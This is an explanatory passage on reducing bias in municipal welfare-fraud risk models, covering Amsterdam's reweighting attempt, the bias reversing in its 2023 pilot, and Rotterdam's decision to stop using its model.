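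Another approach is to change how much each training example counts. Amsterdam tried this after finding that its welfare model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting nearly closed that gap in tests, although it made the model less fair to full-time parents. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It also led to more investigations, and the rate at which they found problems wasn't much better than caseworkers had achieved. The city shelved the model that November. Lighthouse Reports couldn't establish why the bias had reversed, so a company that reweights its data to protect complainants should repeat the audit once the new model is in use.

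An operator can also stop using the model. Rotterdam has not used its own since early 2022, and the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* says that the city stopped developing a replacement because it couldn't rule out bias through information related to origin, such as language skills. The city probably lost little accuracy, since its own evaluation had found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found breaches of the rules in about 21 of every 100 cases, so the model might have found about 32.
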